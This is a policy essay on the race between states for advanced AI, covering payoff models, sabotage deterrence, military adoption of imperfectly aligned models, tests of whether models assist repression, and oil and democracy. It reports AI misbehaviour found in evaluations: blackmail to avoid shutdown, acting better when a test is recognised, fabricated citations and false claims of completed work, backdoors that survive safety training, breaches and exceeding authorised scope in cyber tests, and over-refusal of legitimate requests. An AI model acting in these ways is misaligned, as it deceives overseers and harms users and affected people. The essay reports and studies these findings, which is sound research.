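This game uses invented numbers. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A state that races alone keeps control of its system with probability *p*, gaining 10 while its rival loses 50. If it loses control, both states lose 100. If both race, they cut corners, so control holds with a lower probability *q*. If control holds, each state has an even chance of winning.

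Racing alone is therefore worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than 100/110, or about 0.91. The table gives one state's expected result at two levels of alignment.

| What the states do | *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.95, *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| This state races alone | −12 | 4.5 |
| Both race | −44 | −28 |
| This state holds back while its rival races | −60 | −52.5 |

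With the weaker alignment in the first column, a state that trusts its rival has no reason to race, because racing alone would lower its payoff by 12, so mutual restraint is stable. If it expects its rival to race, it does better by racing too, with a payoff of −44 instead of −60. This is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

With better alignment, racing alone brings a gain of 4.5, and joining a race is still better than staying out. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up at −28, although both would have had 0 if neither had raced. Better alignment helps states that were already racing, whose outcome improves from −44 to −28, but it harms states that had been holding back, because it removes their reason to abstain. Even with perfect alignment, each racing state would have an expected loss of 20, because the loser loses more than the winner gains.

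A model from the research organisation RAND has the same feature. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to finish gets *A*, the other gets a smaller benefit *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either accelerates. If both choose normal development, each has an even chance of being first. If only one does, its chance falls to *x*. Accelerating alone therefore pays when

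(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. Being first is worth an extra 80, so the expected gain from accelerating is 24. If *c* is 40, normal development is stable as long as each country trusts the other, but if better alignment cuts *c* to 10, both accelerate.

Alignment research doesn't always encourage racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from a complete pause to the maximum. If the hazard of disaster is low, racing is stable and permanent joint pacing is not. At intermediate levels, either can be stable. Faster progress in safety research favours pacing, because a firm that waits can expect a safer system later, though even very fast progress doesn't rule out racing. In the worked game, by contrast,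 alignment is fixed, so waiting brings no improvement. States are tempted to race when alignment is already fairly good, but they have a reason to wait if they expect it to be much better next year.

Ordinary citizens may also have different stakes from their rulers. If citizens gain 2 where rulers gain 10, and lose just as much when control fails, their threshold for wanting their state to race alone is 100/102, or about 0.98. When the probability of keeping control is between 0.91 and 0.98, racing alone therefore benefits the rulers in expectation but harms the citizens. At 0.95, the rulers expect to gain 4.5 and the citizens to lose 3.1. People in the rival state, who have no say in the decision, expect to lose 52.5.

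Rulers and citizens may also disagree once a rival has begun to race. Suppose rulers would lose 50 in a defeat but citizens only 10, because the conqueror would keep the schools and hospitals open. At the lower level of alignment, citizens' expected payoff is −32.8 if their state joins the race and −28 if it stays out, so they would prefer to stay out, while their rulers would join. If the conqueror is brutal, though, citizens may also lose 50, and they then have the same reason to join as their rulers. Aschenbrenner's description of authoritarian rule therefore matters a great deal to his case, because fear of foreign tyranny gives citizens a reason to support the race even if their own government would share very little of the gains.

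### How much trust restraint needs

At the lower level of alignment, a state in the worked game should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. The next table changes one payoff at a time.

| Change to the game at *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7 | Trust needed before holding back |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Losing the race costs 100 instead of 50 | 76% |
| Loss of control costs 200 instead of 100 | 16% |
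| The winner gains 50 instead of 10 | No amount is enough |
| The loser gains 5 instead of losing 50 | None |

A change in beliefs can thus turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, or remove the dilemma, even if the technology stays the same. Governments can accept much weaker inspections if they believe that loss of control would be twice as bad, but need much stronger ones if they believe that second place means conquest.

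*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic than Katzke and Futerman, concluding that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Its worked game helps explain why. If a rival will run the risk anyway, and joining in doesn't make disaster more likely, a state faces the same chance of catastrophe whether it races or not, so only the prize affects its choice. The paper also considers a state that sees coming second as an infinite loss. In the worked game, such a state would hold back only if it were certain about its rival.

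But a state does have reason to fear catastrophe if its own participation makes one more likely. In the worked game, a second racer reduces the chance of keeping control from 0.8 to 0.7. If the harm from losing control exceeded 260, that reduction would keep a state out even after its rival had started. Anyone who wants to persuade governments to hold back therefore has to convince them both that the danger is large and that joining a race adds to it.

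The results of these models also depend on who suffers from an accident. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that developers who ignore safety procedures move faster but bear the risk alone. That assumption might fit a company whose product fails in public. A shared loss seems more realistic for a superintelligence that escapes control, and in that case a racing state ignores the half of the damage that its rival would suffer.

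People may also race more readily than these calculations suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested volunteers in a simplified race and reports that falling behind led to unsafe choices. The volunteers weren't heads of government, but leaders who think they are losing may feel similar pressure.

Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic that inspection can create trust. Satellites can detect large data centres. Katzke and Futerman also think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, so inspectors could check it without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces. That distinction now looks doubtful because the companies that train the strongest models also sell them to the public, so an inspector would often be looking at one company doing both kinds of work. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge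 that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power.

Trust is also harder when AGI seems close. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in each of which AGI might arrive, and find that cooperation is easier while AGI seems distant and careful development brings good returns in the meantime. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* similarly finds that verification becomes less effective as AGI seems closer, because there is less time left to punish a cheat. It recommends preparing penalties and rewards that would still apply after AGI arrives. For instance, a country that broke an agreement might lose its share of the later benefits, although a state that had won outright could ignore such a penalty.

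### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also restrain each other without trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state which tries to dominate its rivals through AI should expect them to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost far more, and the rival could sabotage it during construction.

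In the worked game, sabotage can restore the restraint that better alignment removed. Racing alone at the higher level of alignment is worth 4.5. If a state loses 5 when its project is sabotaged, racing has no expected gain once a rival can stop the project about half the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a rival has reason to act whether the racing state would keep control or lose it. The worked game illustrates how little alignment changes this. Against a lone racer, the state that holds back expects to lose 60 when *p* is 0.8 and 52.5 when *p* is 0.95. It would lose 50 even with perfect alignment, so a government can't reassure its enemies by proving that its superintelligence is perfectly obedient.

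Hendrycks and colleagues fear that, without some restraint of this kind, leaders would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They compare this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious time to attack. Striking too early starts a war over a project that may have been harmless, but a government that waits too long may face a system that can defeat the attack. Both sides would be interpreting ambiguous intelligence in a state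 close to paranoia.

He also thinks Hendrycks and colleagues have the Cold War analogy backwards. Nuclear peace relied on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas a standing threat of sabotage encourages it. That criticism applies best to missiles and large cyberattacks. Quiet interference with a training run is a more believable threat, partly because training often goes wrong anyway, but it doesn't deter anyone if nobody notices it.

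*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models American and Chinese choices with sabotage as an option. When the game is played only once, each country sabotages the other, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes growing risks to both countries, such as misuse and misalignment. Here again, better alignment would remove one of the dangers the rivals share.

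### Whether there has to be a winner

Most of these models give a large prize to whoever finishes first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think that expecting such a prize is itself dangerous. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says that a focus on winning distracts governments from keeping the competition stable, and Frelinger adds that fears about the future make countries behave unpredictably. Their strategy is for the United States to prepare to survive whatever course the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

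The worked game suggests why defences could help. If they cut the harm from losing the race from 50 to 20, the trust needed for restraint at the lower level of alignment falls from 57% to 17%. A state can build these defences without its rival's agreement. At the higher level of alignment, defences don't stop the race, because a state still gains by racing while its rival holds back, but they reduce each side's expected loss from 28 to 14.5. These benefits depend on whether the defences would work against a superintelligence.

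Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one state complete dominance. Some advantages would also take years to use, because people have to test discoveries and factories have to make products. The Cipher Brief article similarly argues that the economic gains go to the country that spreads AI through its industries, and that China is probably doing this faster. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares the development of the best systems to a sprint within a longer marathon. A country's benefit from AI is its gains minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a resilient country could overtake the one that develops the best systems first.

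If these writers are right, the loser might benefit from the other state's success. Suppose the loser gains 5 in the worked game, perhaps by adopting the winner's technology. At the lower level of alignment, neither state should race, whatever it expects its rival to do. At the higher level, a state still gains 4.5 by racing alone, but if its rival races, it should wait, because it loses 0.25 by waiting and 3.25 by joining. One state then builds the system and the other copies it. Each would prefer to be the builder, so both could still spend a dangerous period trying to make the other give way, but neither has a reason to keep racing once it is sure that the other won't stop.

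Current evidence favours gradual change, but it comes from systems well short of superintelligence. A two- or three-month gap between American and Chinese models may mean little while people do much of the work of improving them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if AI took over that work entirely, ten thousand copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human, might make ten years of progress in one. A three-month lead at the start would then equal about two and a half years of progress at today's pace, which is within the range Aschenbrenner thought decisive.

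Mazarr accepts that a government might attack if it expects to lose power suddenly, even if the real change would have been slow. He says that neither Washington nor Beijing currently seems to think such a loss is near.

### What rivalry does at home

People who think a foreign state is about to win the AI race usually want secrecy. Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories to "lock down" their research because otherwise China could steal the systems and copy years of work. He had good reason to worry about theft, but a rule that keeps a model's design from foreign spies can also keep it from journalists, courts and most legislators. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy would also make an AI system's hidden loyalty to one official harder to find, since fewer independent auditors could examine the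 system.

Urgency has a similar effect. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises in which participants advised the US government after an AGI arrived. Those who believed that being first would bring an advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Even with nothing really at stake, participants disagreed about how much time was available. A president facing the same disagreement could settle it by declaring an emergency.

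An agreement between rival states to hold back, however, could make a government more accountable to its own citizens. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* stresses that a government has to know what its own AI industry is doing before it can prove anything to a rival. RAND therefore recommends registers of computing power, licences, data centre inspections and incident reports. Citizens need much of the same information to hold their government to account. They would benefit only if the government also showed the records to domestic courts and legislators, and it might prefer to show them only to foreign inspectors.

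Rivalry also diverts AI income to the armed forces, which leaves even a slightly generous ruler with less to share. Suppose two states have equal AI incomes and the winner of a contest between them takes half of the loser's income. Each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined military spending. The difference between winning and losing is then one state's whole income, and each state does best by spending a quarter of its income on the contest. If both incomes rise a hundredfold, military spending does too, and each state still has an even chance of winning.

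In this example, three-quarters of the income remains after spending on the contest, so a state whose AI income was 100 times today's national income would keep 75 times today's national income, far more than its citizens have now. Rivalry alone therefore needn't make people poor. The danger is greater if a state could lose everything, because its rulers might then want to spend nearly everything on avoiding defeat. Katzke and Futerman add that military projects would take resources from civilian uses of AI such as medical research, so citizens may lose useful technology as well as money.

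Competition between states has sometimes helped ordinary people, because a state that neglected its workers and soldiers became weaker than one that didn't. For example, governments that needed mass armies in wartime sometimes extended the vote. The same pressure could protect citizens for a while after advanced AI arrives. If Jackson and the Cipher Brief are right that success depends on using the technology well across a whole economy, a state needs engineers who can repair the machines, nurses who can work with them, and a population healthy and calm enough to cope when they fail. A ruler who diverted school funding to personal luxuries would therefore fall behind rival states.

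But this pressure protects people only as long as the state gets something from them. A ruler who neglects productive citizens falls behind rival states, but once machines do the work better, so does a ruler who spends more on citizens than their remaining usefulness justifies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power, which once depended on wealth and population, to depend increasingly on the quality of its AI systems and the number of chips it has to run them. A government that accepted this forecast and feared a rival would have one more reason to buy chips instead of funding schools.

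## Tests of AI models: obedience, refusal and military use

A government that buys chips instead of funding schools is relying on the AI systems that run on them to do what it wants. Katzke and Futerman think a government would gain no strategic advantage from a superintelligence it couldn't align. Nobody can test this directly yet, but armed forces already use weaker systems that their developers can't fully align. Researchers have measured how often such systems misbehave and whether they refuse requests that would help a ruler repress citizens.

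### Whether an army can use AI it doesn't trust

The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) is an early and blunt statement of the claim. The advocacy group compared a misaligned AI system to a missile that explodes on the launch pad, where it is as likely to hurt its builders as their enemies. Developers correct their models partly by having people review thousands of answers and reward the good ones. The group argued that this works tolerably well while the reviewers are more perceptive than the model, but that a system able to do ten years of military research in a few months might only pretend to accept the correction. If a government told such a system to break into enemy servers, it could break into the government's own servers instead.

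The essay concluded that it wouldn't matter if China got such a system first. That goes too far even on the essay's own assumptions. If a misaligned system might release a plague in the country that built it, people elsewhere have good reason to fear it too.

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a more careful argument that applies to systems well short of superintelligence. It argues that military AI has so far been held back mainly by its limited ability, but that lack of trust will increasingly become the constraint. Organisations now limit the data they give an intelligence system, deny a planning system the authority to carry out its plans, and keep a cyber system in a closed environment under human supervision. These limits make each system less valuable to its owner, and the loss grows as the system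 becomes more capable. CNAS therefore expects the decisive edge to go to "whoever can deploy systems they can actually rely on".

CNAS also distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Developers can improve an inaccurate targeting system by making it more capable, but if the system has learned to aim at the wrong targets, added capability makes it better at hitting them.

In January 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Its strategy calls for the newest AI models to be in service within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and the strategy names testing and certification among the possible obstacles. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's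 new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy has adopted the same trade-off, and that daily users of the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by how fast it adopts AI rather than by how well the AI works. This is mostly fair, though the department also asks for measures of "mission impact" in its strategy. A bigger gap is that the strategy doesn't define alignment or set a limit on acceptable misbehaviour.

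CNAS and the department may disagree less than they seem to, because the claim that a state needs alignment to gain an advantage can mean at least three things:

- A state gains nothing from a system it can't align.
- It gains something, but less than it would from an aligned system.
- It gains a lot until the system's first serious failure, and may then lose everything.

An army benefits from handing a task to a machine if the gain is greater than the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the loss that failure would cause.

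| Task | Gain each time | Loss from a serious failure | Highest failure rate worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a supply report | 1 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Choose and attack an enemy network | 100 | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Command nuclear forces | 1,000 | 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |

An army might, for example, accept one failure in 1,000 tasks from a system that handles supply reports, but require at most one in 10,000 before letting it attack networks and one in 10 million before using it with nuclear weapons. The army would then gain something from a poorly aligned system and much more from a well-aligned one.

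Suppose an army makes 500 network attacks a day with a system that fails seriously once in 10,000 attacks. The first serious failure would come after 20 days on average. In a war as short as the 100-hour ground campaign of 1991, the army would have about an 81% chance of avoiding one, but over a year it should expect about 18. A state could therefore win a short war with a system too unreliable to depend on for long. This calculation treats failures as independent, but CNAS warns that a misaligned system is more likely to repeat its errors in the same direction and to resist correction. The first failure might therefore be much worse than the average one.

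### How present models misbehave

These calculations need a failure rate, which an army has to get largely from tests. CNAS collects evidence that tests can make models look safer than they are. On some of Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more, so some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test.

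Testers can discount a result when the model's output mentions that it may be in a test, but this has become harder. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this later model can often distinguish tests from real use even when its output doesn't mention the difference. CNAS recommends test environments that closely imitate military networks, like the replica networks armed forces already use for cyber training. These should help, but opponents in a war will deliberately create situations that no test included.

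One of the experiments CNAS describes put leading models in a simulated company, where they could read employees' emails and send their own. When the models learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, they regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, and misbehaviour in actual use has been milder so far. CNAS accepts both points but thinks such failures still limit what a developer can promise about how a model will behave in ordinary conditions.

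OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use, which makes the results harder to dismiss. The model sometimes made up facts and citations or claimed to have done things it hadn't, even though its written reasoning showed that the claim was false. An intelligence analyst would probably catch an invented citation in one report, but nobody could check every report if the same model wrote thousands a day.

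Tests may also miss deliberately planted problems. Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until they encountered a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. A foreign spy could exploit this weakness against an army, or an official could use it to make the army's systems secretly loyal to him and turn them against everyone else.

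CNAS notes some improvement: OpenAI and Anthropic both followed models that were especially prone to cheating on tasks with more capable models that misbehaved less. But in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's own models had broken into three real organisations during such tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

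OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, meaning the actions and targets that the user has permitted, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A model that exceeds its scope might damage a company's customer data or, in military use, attack a neutral country's network during a crisis. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model, so its decision is good evidence that a lack of trust can now hold back a system that is otherwise capable enough to sell. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a state that believed it was losing a war might have used the model anyway.

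*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk (2026)*, a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, suggests that governments treat models with access to classified networks as they treat staff with the same access, since either could leak secrets, sabotage work or steal. Anthropic also lists "undermining decisions within major governments" among the ways a misaligned model could cause harm. Armies have never had perfectly loyal staff, and they cope by vetting people, watching them and limiting what each can reach. They can do much of this with AI too, though they will get less out of it. But a flaw in a model is present in every copy, so it could do harm on a larger scale than one disloyal clerk could. Partly for this reason, CNAS wants agencies to consider buying from at least two independent developers.

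The evidence on systems that exist in late 2026 best supports the view that a state gains something from imperfectly aligned AI, but less than it would from aligned AI. The Decoder reports uses ranging from office work to military planning and combat operations. User numbers alone don't prove that these uses make the armed forces stronger, but it would be surprising if none of them did. The Astra decision suggests how much more a developer could offer if it trusted its most capable model.

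The view that the advantage lasts until the first serious failure may be right for cyber operations, where one error can spread quickly. The incidents of 2026 didn't ruin the companies involved, but they happened during tests, not in war. The claim that a state gains nothing is plausible only for systems whose failure would be impossible to survive. Katzke and Futerman were writing about such systems, and no current experiment can confirm or refute their argument.

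An army's distrust of AI also protects citizens, because it keeps human soldiers in the chain of command, and they can refuse unlawful orders. Once the army trusts machines to replace those soldiers, that protection depends on whether the machines would also refuse.

### What models do when someone asks for help with repression

In its published rules, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to be one of the "many hands" in a power grab. According to *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic says that its models shouldn't help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says that its models shouldn't erode civic participation. The effect of such rules depends heavily on how a model applies words such as "illegitimately", because governments also concentrate power lawfully, for example by merging two police forces.

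Few experiments have tested whether models follow such rules, and most date from 2026. For *The Dictatorship Eval*, in March 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall gave five leading models 138 scenarios inspired by historical authoritarian methods, including mass surveillance, disinformation and the persecution of critics. He varied how obvious the purpose of each request was. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, with scores of 4 or higher counting as resistance.

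Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with about half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. For example, Grok designed a court reform that would end judicial independence while appearing to modernise the courts, and DeepSeek produced a score that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests. When requests were spread over a conversation, Claude and GPT still resisted them all, but DeepSeek complied with every one.

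The differences almost disappeared when Hall asked for routine changes to software that already served a repressive purpose. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in the database of a social credit system, which ranks citizens by their behaviour. In a rare exception, Opus 4.6 refused to improve code for identifying dissidents. Hall hadn't yet checked the AI scores against human judgments, but scoring errors could not easily explain a pattern this large. The models' compliance with routine requests is also the most worrying result for citizens, because the everyday work of a repressive state is largely maintenance, and the orders for it may never mention repression.

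Martorell and colleagues tested a wider range of requests on 24 models, half American and half Chinese. In some requests the user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, in others they wanted someone else to lose power, and in the rest they wanted to take power from another party. No request specified a method, so a model couldn't refuse because the method was violent or illegal.

| Request | Average share refused |
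|---|---|
| Gain power that nobody else loses | 3.1% |
| Make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Take power from one individual | 13.8% |
| Take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

Models were three times as likely to refuse when a whole society stood to lose power as when one person did. Citizens would want this difference, but the average model still helped with more than half of the requests directed at a society. How harmful this was depends on what help the models gave. The requests specified no means, so a model could sometimes have suggested lawful ones, such as winning an election. When the researchers combined all three kinds of request, models refused users who already held power slightly more often than newcomers, but the difference was not clear within any one kind.

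The odds that a model refused a request to take power roughly doubled when the same request came from an AI agent rather than a person. In a ministry where AI systems pass work to one another, a model may therefore be more likely to refuse an order from another AI system than one from an official.

A ruler can't count on a model built in their own country to favor the state. When the user and the target came from opposite camps, one American and one Chinese, swapping their nationalities changed the refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points. Both Chinese and American models were slightly more likely to help others take power from the United States than to help the United States take power from others.

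*The Law-Following AI Framework* describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts that sought violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98%. The paper nonetheless calls these refusals fragile. Single prompts also don't reproduce the series of reasonable-looking steps that tends to precede a soldier's hardest legal decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War (2025)* therefore proposes simulating conflicts between AI-run nations to study how well models follow the law on targeting and how much harm to civilians they tolerate.

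A model that refuses most harmful requests can also end up helping someone who keeps trying. In Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of simulated attempts to run influence operations, which use fake accounts and invented content to manipulate opinion. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting help, someone who tried 20 times would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and Anthropic's monitoring might catch a persistent user, but a government running the model on its own computers could turn that monitoring off.

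Developers can improve these results. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic used his scenarios to train and evaluate Claude Opus 4.8, which scored better than earlier models. He wants new scenarios kept secret, because a model trained on the published ones might do well on the test without becoming more reluctant to help a dictator. In a later run on 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of the requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none, according to Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*. The results don't support the blog's conclusion that training a model to refuse dictators makes it less useful for everything else, because a model that refuses these requests may still do ordinary work well.

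None of these experiments closely resembles an official giving orders to a state-controlled system. Hall used no standing instructions, and Martorell and colleagues told each model only that it was a helpful assistant. A ministry could tell its model that every user is an authorised officer and that government lawyers have approved the programme. Nobody has published good evidence on how much such instructions would change the models' answers.

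### Refusals that help the ruler

Models can also refuse requests from citizens. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the setting, using pairs of cities such as Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented cities. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the organising was meant to support the government.

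This matches what political scientists have found about Chinese censorship, which often tolerates complaints but suppresses anything that could bring people together. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's terms, such a model restricts a coordination good without any arrests.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu also found that Chinese models refused substantially more often than models from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' data are less certain evidence of a difference between countries. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance, and it disappeared when they excluded two permissive American models. Their test with swapped cities is more convincing because it compares each model with itself, but it can't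 show whether Chinese regulation, the training data or something else caused the difference.

American companies' models have a related problem: they refuse more often to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* (July 2026) found that models refused 34% of requests for material criticising the authorities in five countries that punish such criticism, and 14% of requests about five countries that don't. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, mostly to computers in the United States, so the user wasn't under a restrictive government's rule. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a case in which Claude agreed to make a pamphlet criticising President Trump or King Charles III but declined to make one about Thailand's king or China's leader.

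This can happen without anyone ordering it. A developer might train a model to be careful around local laws, and the model might then apply Thai law to an Australian. The effect on a Thai dissident abroad is much the same as if someone had ordered it.

A general respect for rules can protect bad rulers too. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested models on requests for help in breaking rules that didn't deserve obedience. In each case, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was unjust, officials applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. Models refused 75.4% of these requests. They engaged with what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, but often still refused to help. When two chatbots received a request from a journalist under authoritarian censorship, one gave useful advice and the other refused.

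The 75.4% figure covers rules made by landlords, schools and employers as well as governments, so it doesn't measure how models treat people living under dictators. Also, one AI model generated the cases and another judged the answers. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes that law-following AI will restrain rulers. A model that refuses to forge evidence for a minister because that is illegal may also refuse to help a citizen get around the minister's censors.

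### Obedience to the state and protection for citizens

CNAS lists "inappropriate whistleblowing" among the failures that national security agencies should worry about. Some reports would be inappropriate, since a model that sees only part of an operation could expose a lawful one and get people killed. But an official running an illegal surveillance programme would also consider it a failure if a model reported the programme to the courts, even though the report might protect thousands of people. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience (2025)* argues that AI teammates should have more freedom to depart from instructions, especially where their judgment is better than a human's. A government might welcome that freedom in a navigation system but not in a system that handles arrests.

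Hall describes both sides of the disagreement over whether models should refuse orders. If models do more of our work, they need good values, or they will serve whoever gives the orders. But a request to "optimise citizen engagement scoring" might describe repression or ordinary administration, and the model often can't distinguish the two. Letting it refuse on suspicion would allow private companies to overrule an elected government. Hall thinks models should first become better at recognising what they are helping to build, and that democratic institutions, regulation and contracts should then settle what the models do about it.

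Accuracy is especially important because unlawful orders are rare in a decent government. Suppose a ministry gives its system 10,000 orders a day and 10 are unlawful. If the system refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and only 1% of the lawful ones, it blocks 9 unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones. About eleven of every twelve refusals would be mistakes, and the minister could demand a version that never refuses and not sound like a tyrant. If the system wrongly refused only one lawful order in 10,000, it would block 9 unlawful orders for each mistake, and that demand would be much harder to defend.

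The Department of War has asked for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was over such usage limits. A model that refused only unlawful orders would satisfy the department's wording. But an army that has learned to be wary of mistaken refusals may prefer a model that leaves all legal questions to the army's own lawyers, and a commander would see that model as better aligned.

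How much a model's refusal protects citizens depends on who is asking. A local police chief with ordinary access to a model can't change it, so if it won't help him track his critics, he has to find another tool or use officers who might object. A head of government can order the developer to retrain the model, or buy one that never refuses. Hall thinks a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails, and therefore wants constitutional limits outside the model. That may overstate the official's power, because retraining takes time and skilled people, and an engineer who receives such an order can resign or tell a newspaper. The power to refuse would then lie with a few dozen engineers rather than the thousands of soldiers who once held it, and with even fewer people if AI systems did the retraining.

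## Historical and statistical studies of governments that did not need their citizens

Some governments have managed without their citizens' taxes, though none has yet replaced its soldiers and clerks with machines. Before oil, the ruling families of Kuwait and Qatar relied on money from local merchants, who could demand a say in return. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made both governments less accountable to those merchants. Other states came to need their people more, because they had to fill mass armies. For four years after 1945, the United States alone had a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb. An aligned AI system might give a ruler income, an army and police all at once. None of these governments had that, so each case can be used to test only part of the argument.

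### Oil and democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether Kuwait and Qatar were typical, using data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's political institutions from 0 to 10 (most democratic) and measured its dependence on oil as fuel exports divided by GDP. He estimated how well this share predicted a state's score five years later, after allowing for its earlier score, income per head, the Muslim share of its population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the year.

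For each additional percentage point of GDP that came from fuel exports, a country's score was about 0.035 points lower. In countries such as Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, where these exports came to about 45% of GDP, that amounts to about 1.5 points. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory behind the intelligence curse. Farming employs many people, who usually receive the income directly, whereas oil wells and mines employ few people and the state collects much of the proceeds.

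Ross's equation predicts that rich and poor countries would lose the same amount of democracy if resource income grew to the same share of their economies. He calculates that a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per head was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Most of this difference arises because the same field is a much smaller part of the richer economy. The equation stops giving plausible predictions at resource incomes well below the largest forecasts for AI. With resource income 100 times the size of the existing economy, it predicts a *more* democratic country, because income per head keeps rising while the oil share can't exceed 100%.

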